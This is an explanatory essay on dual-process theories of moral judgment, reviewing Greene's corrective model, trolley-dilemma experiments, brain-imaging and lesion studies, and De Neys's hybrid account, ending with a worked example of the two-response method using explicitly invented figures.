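# Intuition, deliberation and human moral judgment: the dual-process debate and what it predicts for machines

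## Moral dilemmas, intuition and deliberation: the basic ideas

Dual-process moral psychology explains people's moral judgments by the interaction of two kinds of thinking, one quick and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. Its best-known theory comes from the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene, who published an influential brain-imaging study of moral dilemmas with colleagues in 2001. Greene argues that intuition tends to lead people to reject harming one person to save several, while deliberation tends to lead them to accept it. Psychologists have tested this claim since then, mostly with short fictional cases, and still disagree about whether it is true.

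Two of these cases recur throughout the literature. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The trolley will kill him, but his body will stop it. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the runaway trolley in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later added the footbridge. Psychologists use the term "sacrificial dilemmas" for cases like these, in which harming one person or a few would save more.

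The same number of people live and die in both cases, yet most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the man. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, describe this as the usual finding. But Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, did not find clear disapproval of pushing the man. They collected answers from 70,000 website visitors, and on average across countries, 81% would sacrifice the one in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case. These percentages do not describe any country's population, because the visitors chose to take part and roughly a third were young, college-educated men. The ordering is much more reliable, since the switch case had more support than the footbridge case in all 42 countries. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving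 sacrificial dilemmas*, found the same order in English and Chinese samples.

The cases differ in two ways that seem to matter. The man on the bridge is the means of stopping the trolley, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect. Pushing also takes bodily force. Awad and colleagues included a third case in which the diverted trolley stops only because it hits the one worker, so he is a means but nobody touches him. Approval fell in between, at 72%. Caviola and Greene report a study that varied only the force, in which 59% approved of using a switch to drop the man through a trap door and 31% approved of pushing him. Greene's explanation is that pushing sets off a strong emotional intuition, which deliberation seldom overrides.

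### Why a verdict is not a line of reasoning

Researchers call approval of the sacrifice a utilitarian judgment and rejection of it a deontological judgment. In moral philosophy, utilitarianism is the theory that one should always do whatever produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone equally. Deontological theories hold that duties and rights limit what one may do for the sake of good results. In the experiments, though, the terms label only the verdicts, so someone who would hit the switch need not accept utilitarianism or even have heard of it. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) more carefully call these judgments "characteristically" utilitarian or deontological.

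People can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, points out that ordinary morality already gives weight to numbers and allows one duty to outweigh another. Most people think lying is wrong, but very few think it wrong to lie to prevent a murder. Someone who weighs the duty not to harm against the duty to help, and decides that saving five lives matters more, is not reasoning in a distinctively utilitarian way. A utilitarian must always maximise welfare and count a stranger's welfare equally with their own child's. Kahane adds that Foot and Thomson took utilitarianism to be false and used trolley cases to work out why one may turn a trolley onto one person but may not, say, kill a healthy man to give his organs to five patients.

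Some people may also approve of the sacrifice because the harm bothers them less. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, gave 194 Americans four footbridge-type dilemmas. Those who approved more often scored higher on a psychopathy questionnaire (a correlation of 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). They were also more lenient about business wrongdoing, such as an executive padding his expense account (0.25). Psychopathy scores account for less than a tenth of the variation in verdicts, so the results hardly show that people who would push the man are callous, but they do show that a high rate of utilitarian verdicts is not by itself a sign of concern for the greater good.

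Rejection is just as ambiguous, because the deontological answer in the standard cases is also to do nothing. A person who dislikes intervening in general will therefore look like a person who respects a rule against killing. Gawronski and Ng separate the two with a variant in which the man is already falling from the bridge and the bystander could grab his arm, so respecting the rule means acting. Someone who would neither push the man nor catch him is probably averse to acting, whatever they think about killing.

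Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that to infer people's reasoning from their verdicts, a researcher has to assume that people use only utilitarian or deontological reasoning, that each kind always leads to its own verdict, and that nobody makes a mistake. If a group splits evenly on a dilemma, half may have reasoned each way, but the same split would appear if everybody had guessed, or if everybody had reasoned in one way and gone wrong half the time. Quinlan and Cohen conclude that much of the evidence for Greene's theory is circular. That conclusion goes further than the example supports. If an experimenter changes only how people think and their verdicts change, the experimenter has learned something about thinking however the verdicts are labelled, although what the change means is still open.

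### Intuition and deliberation

Intuition, or Type 1 processing, is fast, effortless and does not depend on working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they use it. Deliberation, or Type 2 processing, is slower, effortful and depends on working memory. A well-known puzzle illustrates both. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents. A little checking shows that the bat alone would then cost $1.10, and that the ball must cost 5 cents.

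The distinction between Type 1 and Type 2 processes is rougher than the names suggest. The lecture notes *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement* treat speed, automaticity and low use of working memory as matters of degree, so strictly a process can only be called faster than another, not simply fast. Greene also holds that Type 1 processes are unconscious and Type 2 processes conscious, a further claim that is harder to test.

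Whether someone follows a rule or weighs costs and benefits is also separate from whether they decide by intuition or deliberation. A person can apply a rule after long thought, and can see immediately that five lives are more than one. *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2026) introduces a questionnaire that asks people how they reached a particular decision. Reliance on rules varied independently of reliance on cost–benefit reasoning, and reliance on intuition varied independently of reliance on deliberation. People's reports of their own thinking are imperfect, so this evidence is suggestive at best, but it is a reason not to build Greene's pairing of intuition with rules into the definitions.

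### Four ways to change how much people deliberate

If deliberation changes people's moral verdicts, then making them deliberate more or less should change those verdicts. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) reviews the four standard techniques for manipulating deliberation.

In a cognitive load experiment, people do a second task while they judge a dilemma. An experimenter might show participants a complicated pattern of dots on a four-by-four grid, ask them to remember it, present the dilemma, and then test their memory of the dots. A comparison group remembers an easy pattern, or nothing. The technique works only if remembering the dots takes up working memory that deliberation needs and intuition does not, and if participants keep trying to remember the dots while they consider the dilemma.

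Under time pressure, participants must answer within, say, 5 or 10 seconds; under time delay, they must wait 10 or 20 seconds before answering. Time pressure works as intended only if people can read and understand the case before the deadline but lack time to think it over. Time delay works only if they spend the wait thinking about the case.

Induction uses instructions or primes to put people in an intuitive or reflective frame of mind. Some experimenters ask participants to think carefully and logically, or to go with their first reaction. Others first give them trick questions, such as the bat-and-ball problem, hoping that a reflective mood carries over. The method works only if people can change how they think on request. They may instead guess what the experimenter wants and respond accordingly.

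Ego depletion means tiring people out before they make a judgment. In 2007 Killgore and colleagues tested 26 people after 53 hours without sleep; other researchers use stress or a taxing mental task. They assume that fatigue leaves people less able or less willing to deliberate. But a sleepless or frightened person differs from a rested one in mood as well as stamina, so depletion is perhaps the least clean of the four methods.

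Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, tested whether many versions of these techniques, though not depletion, change how people think. They gave 3,667 British adults five reasoning problems with known answers, including the bat and ball problem. The control group got 2.24 right on average. Time pressure, cognitive load and an instruction to rely on emotion all lowered the score. Enforced waiting and an instruction to rely on reason did not raise it, but a longer training exercise about common errors did.

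So any difference between hurried and delayed people probably comes from the hurrying, and the delayed group may have deliberated no more than people usually do. Participants under time pressure met the 5-second limit on only 30% of the questions. They also gave more answers that were neither correct nor the tempting wrong one, which looks more like confusion than intuition. The questions were not moral dilemmas, where the techniques might work better or worse.

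### How to read the effect sizes

These studies measure verdicts on different scales, so researchers convert the results to a common one, usually Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of answers within a group), with a small correction for small samples. Suppose participants rate the sacrifice from 1 to 7, the standard deviation is 1.5 points, and the deliberating group averages 0.3 points higher. Then *g* is 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small. If we drew one person at random from each group, the one from the deliberating group would give the higher rating about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if deliberation made no difference. At a *g* of 0.5, conventionally called medium, this rises to about 64%.

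Researchers often compare yes-or-no verdicts using an odds ratio. The odds of approval are the number of people who approve divided by the number who do not. With the averages that Awad and colleagues report, the odds are 81 to 19, or about 4.3, for the switch and 51 to 49, or about 1.04, for the footbridge. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 4.1, where 1 would mean no difference. The approval rate for the switch is only about 1.6 times the rate for the footbridge, so an odds ratio of 4.1 does not mean that four times as many people approved.

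Any such figure comes from a limited sample, so researchers report it with a confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data. If they repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. The interval's width depends mostly on the number of people. With 28 in each of two groups, the interval for *g* extends about 0.5 either side of the estimate, so researchers cannot distinguish a small effect from none, or from a fairly large one. With 400 in each group, it extends about 0.14 either side.

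Rehren pooled 68 studies and found an average effect of *g* = 0.06, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.12. A positive *g* means that more deliberation goes with more utilitarian verdicts. The interval barely includes zero, and even its upper end is below what counts as a small effect.

### Two questions, and the rival answers

Whether deliberation makes verdicts more utilitarian is a separate question from whether it makes them more accurate. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the bat-and-ball puzzle suggests that intuition errs and deliberation corrects it. Anyone can check the answer to that puzzle, but the footbridge case has no answer that everybody accepts. Caviola and Greene, who are sympathetic to utilitarianism, grant that there is little agreement on the moral truth. They note that people who do well on puzzles like the bat-and-ball also tend to give more utilitarian verdicts,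 but that this does not show utilitarianism is the better theory.

An experimenter can settle the first question by counting verdicts. Answering the second requires some standard of correctness, or a substitute for one, such as whether people judge a case the same way when only its wording changes. The answer to one question doesn't settle the other. Deliberation might push people towards sacrifice in cases where sacrifice is wrong. Or it might leave the share of utilitarian verdicts unchanged and still improve people's judgments, by making them less sensitive to things they themselves would call irrelevant.

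There are four main positions on the first question. In Greene's corrective model, a deontological intuition comes first, and people reach a utilitarian judgment when deliberation overrides it. Wim De Neys and others hold that both answers can come to mind intuitively, and that deliberation often serves to justify whichever is stronger. Defenders of a single-process view think that people weigh all the considerations together, and that answers are slow because the considerations are closely balanced, not because a second kind of thinking is involved. Bertram Gawronski and others have argued that deliberation can strengthen respect for moral norms, which would reverse Greene's prediction. Research on cooperation has its own theory, the social heuristics hypothesis, in which intuition favours whatever is usually advantageous in daily life, often cooperation, and deliberation adapts behaviour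 to the particular situation.

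## Greene's view: deliberation overrides an emotional response

Greene started from philosophers' failure to find a principle that fits people's verdicts on the switch case, the footbridge case and their many variants. *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene et al., 2001) points out that a rule against using someone as a means does not fit these verdicts, because most people still approve of diverting the trolley when it stops only by hitting the worker.

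Greene's answer was that pushing sets off a stronger emotional response than hitting a switch. He was describing how people judge, and did not claim that any verdict was right or wrong. Greene (2014) later argued, in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, that the psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results.

### How the theory works

Suppose someone is considering the footbridge case. When she pictures shoving the man, she feels an immediate aversion, without choice or reasoning, which inclines her to call the act wrong. She also sees a reason to push him, since his death would save five people. In Greene's theory this cost–benefit reasoning belongs to deliberation, so it takes attention and working memory. The two responses conflict, and in most people the aversion is stronger, so they reject the sacrifice. Those who approve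 have to keep the cost–benefit answer in mind and override the aversion, which takes effort. In the switch case the aversion is weak, so most people give the cost–benefit answer.

Greene compares this with the Stroop task, in which people see a word such as "red" in green ink and have to name the colour of the ink. Reading is automatic, so the word interferes with naming the colour. Someone who approves of pushing the man also has to override an automatic response.

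If Greene is right, cases like the footbridge should engage emotional processing in the brain more than cases like the switch. People who have lost the emotional response through brain damage should approve of pushing more often than healthy people do. A distracting task should interfere with utilitarian judgments but not with deontological ones. And people who deliberate more, or are better at it, should approve of the sacrifice more often. Greene and others have looked for evidence of each prediction using quite different methods, and the strength of his case lies in the combined evidence.

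The theory is vague about how the conflict ends, as Quinlan and Cohen point out. If the two processes raced and the first to finish gave the answer, they would not interfere with each other, and the quick emotional answer would nearly always win. Interference requires the mind to wait until both have finished, but then deontological answers should be slow as well. Greene has not put the theory into equations that would settle which of these he means. The criticism is fair, and it matters most for predictions about speed. It doesn't undermine the prediction about brain damage, since a person without the aversion should approve more often however the conflict ends.

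### Personal dilemmas and personal force

Measurements of brain activity are too noisy for a comparison of just two stories, so Greene's group needed a set of "personal" dilemmas that resembled the footbridge case and a set of "impersonal" ones that resembled the switch case. A dilemma was personal if the action would cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or to members of a particular group, and the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. The last condition reflects the idea that pushing someone creates a new harm, while diverting a trolley only redirects one that was already on its way. Two coders sorted the dilemmas by these criteria. Besides the footbridge case, the personal set included stealing one person's organs to give to five others and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The impersonal set included the switch case, voting for a policy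 that would cause more deaths than its alternatives, and keeping the money from a lost wallet.

Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, describes that distinction as a guess he had expected to revise or replace. By then his group was working on a narrower idea, personal force. An agent uses personal force when his own muscles directly produce the force that acts on the victim, as when he pushes with his hands or a pole. Using a switch to drop a man through a trap door involves no personal force, which fits the finding that people approve of it more often than of pushing him. Greene's group proposed that personal force matters in combination with intention, so that people object most when someone uses it to harm a victim on purpose.

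Greene insists that the dual-process theory does not depend on any of this. It requires that something about the footbridge case sets off a strong aversion, but it could be right even if every account so far of what does so is wrong. He also grants that a single process could weigh the three criteria for a personal harm against the number of lives saved and produce the verdicts people give. The difference between people's verdicts on the footbridge and switch cases is therefore no evidence for two processes, however reliably it appears.

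### The imaging studies of 2001 and 2004

Greene's group ran two experiments for the 2001 paper, each with nine undergraduates. The participants read 60 dilemmas, some of which had no moral content, such as whether to travel by bus or by train. They had up to 46 seconds to read each one and press a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Meanwhile, a scanner recorded their brain activity using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures it indirectly through changes in the blood.

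The medial frontal gyrus, posterior cingulate gyrus and angular gyrus were more active during the personal dilemmas than during the others. Earlier studies had linked all three areas to emotion. Areas previously linked to working memory were less active during the personal dilemmas. The second experiment gave nearly the same results, although one of the working-memory differences, in the middle frontal gyrus, did not reappear. Greene's group also tested whether emotional wording alone could explain the activity in the three emotion-related areas. Five participants named the ink colours of emotional and neutral words, and the emotional words did not significantly activate those areas.

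Nine people is very few, though it helps that a second nine showed almost the same pattern. A more serious limitation, as Quinlan and Cohen note, is that the experimenters compared types of dilemma rather than types of verdict, so the results do not show that people use one part of the brain to approve of a sacrifice and another to reject it. The two sets of dilemmas also differ in more than emotion, since keeping money from a lost wallet involves no killing. Greene reported one result about verdicts in 2001, that people took longer to approve of personal harms than to reject them, but a later reanalysis overturned it and Greene accepted the correction.

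*The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), the next imaging study by Greene's group, compared difficult and easy personal dilemmas. In one of these, the crying baby dilemma, enemy soldiers are searching for a group of hidden people, and a parent in the group can keep the soldiers from finding and killing everybody only by smothering their own baby. The experimenters treated a dilemma as difficult for a participant if that participant took a long time to answer it. The anterior cingulate cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex were more active during difficult dilemmas. On one influential view, the anterior cingulate cortex monitors conflict between competing responses. People use the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex for abstract reasoning and for controlling their responses.

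Greene (2004) then reported that several frontal and parietal regions, including the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, were more active when participants approved of the sacrifice than when they rejected it. This supports the theory much more directly, because the dilemmas were all personal and only the verdicts differed. But part of the posterior cingulate, which Greene had counted as an emotional area in 2001, was also more active during utilitarian judgments. His group conceded that one cannot simply assign utilitarian judgments to cognition and the rest to emotion. Quinlan and Cohen observe that the group also did not report any emotional area that was more active when people rejected the sacrifice. For the emotional half of the theory, the group relied on the comparison from 2001.

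### What activity in a brain area can show

Greene uses these studies to infer mental processes from activity in brain areas. Researchers call this reverse inference, and the philosopher Colin Klein has argued that it makes the imaging data an extremely weak test of Greene's theory. Most brain areas take part in many processes, so activity in one area can be weak evidence of any particular process. Suppose a region becomes active in 80% of tasks that involve emotion and in 40% of tasks that do not. If we initially thought a task was 50% likely to involve emotion, seeing the region active would raise that probability to about 67%. If the region were instead active in 70% of the tasks without emotion, the probability would rise only to about 53%.

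Greene's "emotional" areas may well be of this kind. They belong largely to what neuroscientists now call the default mode network, which is active when people rest and let their minds wander. Greene's side took this as a sign that people at rest do some of the same social and emotional thinking as when they judge dilemmas. But Quinlan and Cohen cite more recent evidence that activity in the network reflects how much detail a person holds in mind rather than the emotional tone of the experience. A story about pushing a man off a bridge might then activate the network because the story is vivid. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex raises a similar difficulty, since people use it for working memory and for decisions in general.

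Greene replies that his group predicted the result in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex before they looked for it, and that general doubts about brain imaging do not explain why the prediction came true. He also replies that the theory doesn't depend on imaging alone, because evidence from patients, behaviour and individual differences also supports it. The prediction counts for something, since the region could have failed to respond. But anyone who thinks that approving of a grisly act takes extra thought, whether or not that thought is cost–benefit reasoning, would also have expected the region to be active. The appeal to other evidence is the better reply, and it means that the theory depends on that evidence.

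### Patients with brain damage

In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. People with this damage can often reason well but have weakened emotional responses. In dilemmas that divide healthy people, such as the footbridge, the patients approved of the sacrifice far more often than the comparison groups did. According to Greene, they made about five times as many utilitarian judgments. Six patients are too few to give a reliable ratio, but other researchers have found the same pattern in more patients with this damage.

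Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza argued that this result counted against Greene. The damage affected a frontal region to which he had assigned a part in utilitarian judgment, so they thought the patients should have made fewer such judgments. Greene replied that the important damage was to the middle of the frontal lobes. He said it had removed the aversion, so the patients had nothing to suppress, and that the area that does the cost–benefit reasoning was intact. Quinlan and Cohen regard this as adjusting the theory after the fact, and they note that the 2004 study had not tied that area specifically to utilitarian verdicts in difficult dilemmas. They are right about the anatomy of reasoning, but Greene's reply is more consistent on emotion than they allow, since he had placed the emotional response in the middle of the frontal lobes from the beginning.

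Other patients show the opposite pattern. Cornelia McCormick and colleagues reported in 2016 that people with damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for memory and for imagining events, gave many more deontological verdicts than healthy people. Measurements of the patients' sweating and their own reports both suggested that emotion dominated their judgments. Mieke Verfaellie and colleagues found something similar in 2021, although Carl Craver and colleagues had not in 2016. In 2022 Jack van Honk and colleagues reported more deontological judgments in people with damage to the basolateral amygdala, which helps people to choose actions for their results. If damage in one place makes verdicts more utilitarian and damage in another makes them less so, a single undivided process is hard to believe in, but one could still produce both patterns if it weighs several considerations and each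 kind of damage removes a different one.

These studies are better evidence than brain scans that emotion influences verdicts, because in them something has interfered with the emotion. They are much weaker evidence about deliberation, since a patient who feels no aversion to pushing the man may approve at once, without effortful reasoning. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* makes the general point that a person can reach a utilitarian judgment through stronger control over an emotional response, or because the response was weak to begin with. To show that deliberation affects verdicts, researchers have to interfere with deliberation.

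### The 2008 load experiment

Greene's group tried this in 2008 with 82 participants. The psychologist Liane Young had shown Greene that the response times from 2001 did not support the theory, and he wanted better evidence. The group used only high-conflict personal dilemmas, in which killing one person would save several and people disagree about whether to do it. Each dilemma appeared on a screen letter by letter. In one condition, participants read it and answered. In the load condition, a stream of digits also ran beneath the text, and participants pressed a key whenever they saw a 5.

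Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* explains that the experiment was meant to test for a cause, not just a correlation. If utilitarian judgments depend on deliberation and the digit task takes up some of the capacity for it, people doing the task should make fewer utilitarian judgments and take longer over those they do make. Their deontological judgments should not change.

Participants took longer to reach utilitarian judgments under load. Their deontological judgments were slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. The selective slowing also appeared when the group analysed the data by dilemma instead of by person, so it did not come from one or two unusual dilemmas. But participants who had to watch for the digit 5 were about as likely to make utilitarian judgments, sacrificing one person for several, as those who did not.

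This combination is hard to interpret. Greene's group had predicted slower utilitarian judgments, fewer of them, or both, so they could count the result as a success. Quinlan and Cohen call it partial support. On a reading that favors Greene, the load made deliberation harder but not impossible, and participants compensated by taking more time. If the digits had blocked deliberation altogether, some people would have fallen back on the aversion. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't show it. The experiment shows that something involved in reaching a utilitarian verdict competes with watching for digits. It doesn't show that people who deliberate less reach different verdicts, which is the claim that matters most for the corrective model. Later experimenters have tested that claim with much larger samples.

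Greene also divided the participants into those who often gave utilitarian judgments and those who seldom did. The load had its selective effect in both groups. Without load, however, the frequent utilitarians gave utilitarian answers faster than deontological ones, and the others did the reverse. Greene took this to mean that some additional process speeds up utilitarian answers in people who favour them, and left the matter for future research. The result fits poorly with the idea of an effortful override, because people who give the utilitarian answer faster than the alternative do not seem to be struggling against an opposing impulse.

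### Do better reasoners give more utilitarian verdicts?

Other studies compare people, and report that those who enjoy thinking hard, have a larger working memory or do well on puzzles like the bat and ball tend to approve of sacrifices more often. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists several such findings and one conflicting result. Greene cites Moore, Clark and Kane for a link between working memory and utilitarian judgments, but Quinlan and Cohen quote them as finding no support for the idea that people must override their emotions to endorse such sacrifices.

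The most thorough work of this kind is by Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*. They ran eight studies and report 4,204 participants in total, though the samples they list for the individual studies add up to 3,411.

Two of the studies used ordinary sacrificial dilemmas. In one, 1,127 people who had judged 13 dilemmas online at some point since 2005 filled in questionnaires about their thinking style, and some also solved logic problems. In the other, 109 people in a laboratory answered puzzles of the bat-and-ball kind and judged four dilemmas. Most associations between reasoning and utilitarian judgment were positive, but their average did not differ reliably from zero. A Bayesian analysis favoured no association by only about 2.5 to 1, too little to settle the question. In a third study, 50 people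 judged 20 dilemmas and had brain scans. Those who made more utilitarian judgments had a thicker cortex in part of the right dorsolateral prefrontal region. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that inferring better reasoning from this is another reverse inference.

The remaining five studies, with about 2,100 participants in total, produced the main result. Patil and colleagues suspected that ordinary dilemmas hide the association, because someone can approve of a sacrifice either out of concern for the greater good or out of indifference to the harm. They used process dissociation to estimate the two separately. In this method, participants judge matched pairs of cases. In one pair, animals would be sacrificed in experiments that could lead to a life-saving drug in one case and a cosmetic in the other. Concern for the animals and concern for the overall result both count against the cosmetic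 experiments, but they conflict over the drug. Researchers use the answers to calculate a utilitarian tendency, U, and a deontological tendency, D. Higher scores on measures of reasoning were associated with a higher U on average and had no reliable association with D. All but one of the individual associations with U were positive, though many were not statistically significant.

Questionnaires about thinking style may partly measure how people like to see themselves, so four of these studies used a game instead. In one version, participants choose between two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet, but on 30% of trips it goes to the other one, and the chance of finding treasure changes gradually. Suppose a participant picks the blue ship, it makes a rare trip to the other planet, and she finds treasure there. If she simply repeats choices that led to treasure, she will pick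 the blue ship again. If she uses her knowledge of where the ships usually go, she will switch, because the other ship is more likely to take her back to that planet.

Psychologists call the habit of repeating rewarded actions "model-free" and planning from a map of causes and effects "model-based". Fiery Cushman, a co-author, has proposed that deontological aversion is model-free, because experience has attached a negative value to actions such as pushing, and that people reach utilitarian judgments by model-based thinking about outcomes. If so, people who plan more in the spaceship game should have a higher U. Patil and colleagues call the support for this modest.

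People who reason more, or better, seem to give more weight to saving lives. This does not show that deliberating changes anyone's verdict, because the studies are correlational, as Patil and colleagues say. Good reasoners may have different intuitions, and see at a glance that five lives outweigh one. They may be more at ease with artificial stories, and more willing to accept that the man's body really would stop a trolley. Education or upbringing could produce both the puzzle scores and the verdicts. Patil and colleagues add that good reasoners may be better at calming their emotional response, in which case reasoning would matter, but not as a cost–benefit analysis. If good reasoners differ mainly in their intuitions, making someone think for longer might not change her verdict.

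### What Greene now gives up and what he keeps

In 2023 Greene published a commentary on an article in which De Neys argues that both answers to a moral dilemma can come to mind without deliberation. Greene had long thought of his two processes as fast and slow, following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, but he writes that De Neys makes a compelling case against this. He cites seven papers that found utilitarian answers no slower than deontological ones, and three, including his own load experiment, that found the opposite. He therefore drops the idea that the deontological answer comes to mind first. He now says that both answers come to mind quickly and that people need further processing to decide between them.

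Greene still holds that the two answers come from different processes. He relies mainly on patients with brain damage, since damage to different areas pushes verdicts in opposite directions. He also still holds that the deontological answer is more emotional and, in one sense, more intuitive. It comes from a feeling that the act is wrong, which varies with whether the agent pushes the victim or uses a switch. That difference affects people without their noticing, and they find it hard to defend. The utilitarian answer comes from an explicit understanding of costs and benefits. Greene calls it recognisably rational and cites the finding by Patil and colleagues that people who favour it also do better on problems outside morality. He thinks Cushman's distinction between model-free and model-based thinking best explains the difference between the two answers, and he finds the evidence for it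 compelling.

This is a bigger change than Greene suggests. In 2009 he offered the load experiment as his direct evidence that utilitarian judgments depend on deliberation. In 2023 he asks readers to look beyond response times and cognitive load to the other evidence, which bears on whether there are two processes, not on how much effort either takes. "Rational" has replaced "deliberative", but a judgment can be rational without deliberation, because a person can grasp instantly that five is more than one. Greene accepts this, at least for choices as simple as five lives against one. For such choices, the 2023 version of the theory gives no reason to expect that people with more time to think will be more willing to push.

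## The view that both answers come intuitively

Greene made his 2023 concession in response to Wim De Neys, a psychologist in Paris who thinks that a moral dilemma brings two intuitions to mind at once. A person who reads the footbridge case immediately feels that pushing the man would be wrong and sees just as quickly that it would save more people, so she can reach either answer without deliberating. She usually answers with whichever intuition is stronger, and if she then thinks it over, she mostly confirms that answer. Psychologists call this a hybrid account. It keeps the distinction between intuition and deliberation, but holds that intuition can also produce the answer that saves more people, which Greene had attributed only to deliberation.

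The answer people give depends mostly on which intuition is stronger. The deontological intuition is usually stronger in the footbridge case and the utilitarian one in the switch case. When the two are about equally strong, people feel unsure and are more likely to stop and think.

Greene's corrective model explains the same verdicts about as well, so the verdicts alone aren't enough to choose between the two accounts. The accounts differ on which answers people can reach before they deliberate.

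### What prompts people to deliberate?

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, objects to what he calls exclusivity, the assumption that intuition cannot produce the answer that a theory assigns to deliberation. His first objection is conceptual. People deliberate about some problems and not others, so something must prompt them. They may be prompted by noticing that their intuitive answer conflicts with another answer. But if only deliberation can produce the other answer, they would have to be deliberating already to notice the conflict.

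De Neys considers several ways to explain how people might detect a conflict between an intuitive answer and a deliberate one before they have deliberated. Perhaps people always deliberate a little, and this is enough to detect the conflict. But if light deliberation can produce the utilitarian answer, that answer doesn't take much effort after all, and if it can't, it cannot detect the conflict either. Perhaps a third process compares the two answers, but it would also need both of them first. If people instead deliberated fully all the time, they would waste scarce capacity on trivial questions, and their quick answers would have to wait for their slow ones. The hybrid account avoids the problem because two intuitions can conflict before anybody deliberates.

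The argument assumes that only a conflict between answers can prompt deliberation. De Neys allows that people also deliberate when no answer comes to mind or when events contradict their expectations. Someone might also slow down because the question is about killing a person, before she has any rival answer in mind. But people hardly need to deliberate about whether to kill five people to save one, so the subject of killing may not be enough to slow them down. The argument therefore gives some reason to expect that people have a utilitarian intuition, but it takes experiments to find out whether they do.

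### Do people who reject the sacrifice notice the numbers?

Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, looked for signs of conflict in people who give deontological answers. If these people never consider how many lives are at stake, they should be as confident in refusing to kill one person to save five as in refusing to kill five to save one. If they consider the numbers only by deliberating, they should be less confident in the first refusal, and a distracting task should reduce the gap in confidence. If they grasp the numbers intuitively, the gap should remain when they are distracted.

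Białek and De Neys recruited 650 people online for three studies. Each participant judged four dilemmas, each with five lives against one: the switch case, a missile heading for one of two airliners, deadly fumes in a hospital, and a tour guide stuck in the mouth of a cave as the tide rises. Two appeared in the usual form and two in a reversed form, in which the action would kill the larger group to save the smaller.

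Participants first read the background to a dilemma. They then saw a pattern of dots to remember, read the part that described the choice, and answered. In the first two studies they also rated their confidence from 1 to 7 before they had to recognise the pattern. Half had to remember five scattered dots and half an easy row of four. Because the dots came before the choice, nobody could settle on an answer before the memory load began. The experimenters excluded about a quarter of the participants because they did poorly on the memory task and might have ignored the dots.

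The first study asked participants whether they would perform the action. Those who rejected the usual kind of sacrifice were 0.66 points less confident than when they rejected a reversed one. The second study asked whether the action was morally acceptable, and the difference was 0.64 points. The third replaced the confidence rating with ratings of how hard the decision was and how conflicted the participant felt, and the average of the two was 0.60 points higher for the usual dilemmas. The difficult dot pattern did not reliably reduce the difference in any of the studies. When Białek and De Neys pooled the data from all participants, including those who approved of the sacrifice, the results were about 33 times as likely under a model without an effect of load as under one with it.

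This is good evidence that people who reject the sacrifice have noticed the numbers, although the main comparison includes only 175 people because most participants approved of the sacrifice. It is weaker evidence that they feel inclined to approve. Killing five to save one is wrong on any view, so people could be more confident in rejecting it just because there is an additional reason against it. Białek and De Neys discuss a related argument but take no position on it. Understanding a dilemma arguably requires seeing that each side has something in its favor, in which case Greene's theory may have been a hybrid one from the start.

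Participants also had no deadline. In the first study, those with the difficult dot pattern typically took about 15 seconds to read the choice and answer it, which leaves time for some thought despite the load. The load made people in that study less willing to sacrifice, as Greene would predict, but only in two of the four dilemmas, and it had no such effect in the later studies. Białek and De Neys therefore don't deny that deliberation can contribute to utilitarian judgments, but they leave open whether it justifies the utilitarian intuition, suppresses the deontological one, or weighs the two against each other.

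### Asking the same person twice

People who feel a conflict might still need to deliberate to resolve it in favour of the sacrifice. To test this, researchers have to find out which answer a person would have given before deliberating.

Researchers test this view with the two-response method, which Thompson, Turner and Pennycook used for reasoning problems in 2011. A participant reads a dilemma and gives the first answer that comes to mind, under a tight deadline and while remembering a complicated pattern. She then sees the dilemma again and gives a final answer, with no deadline or pattern to remember. This shows whether each person changes her answer when she has more time, whereas experiments that compare a hurried group with an unhurried one show only whether the groups differ on average.

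Each person can approve of the sacrifice both times, reject it both times, switch from rejecting to approving, or switch from approving to rejecting. The following figures for 100 people are invented to show how the calculation works.

| First answer | Final answer | People |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | 60 |
| Reject | Reject | 25 |
| Reject | Approve | 10 |
| Approve | Reject | 5 |

Of the 70 people who approve in the end, 60 approved from the start, so 86% of the final utilitarian answers were already utilitarian. Only the other 10 people changed their minds as the corrective model describes. The share would be zero if everyone who approved had done so, and about 50% if first answers were random guesses.

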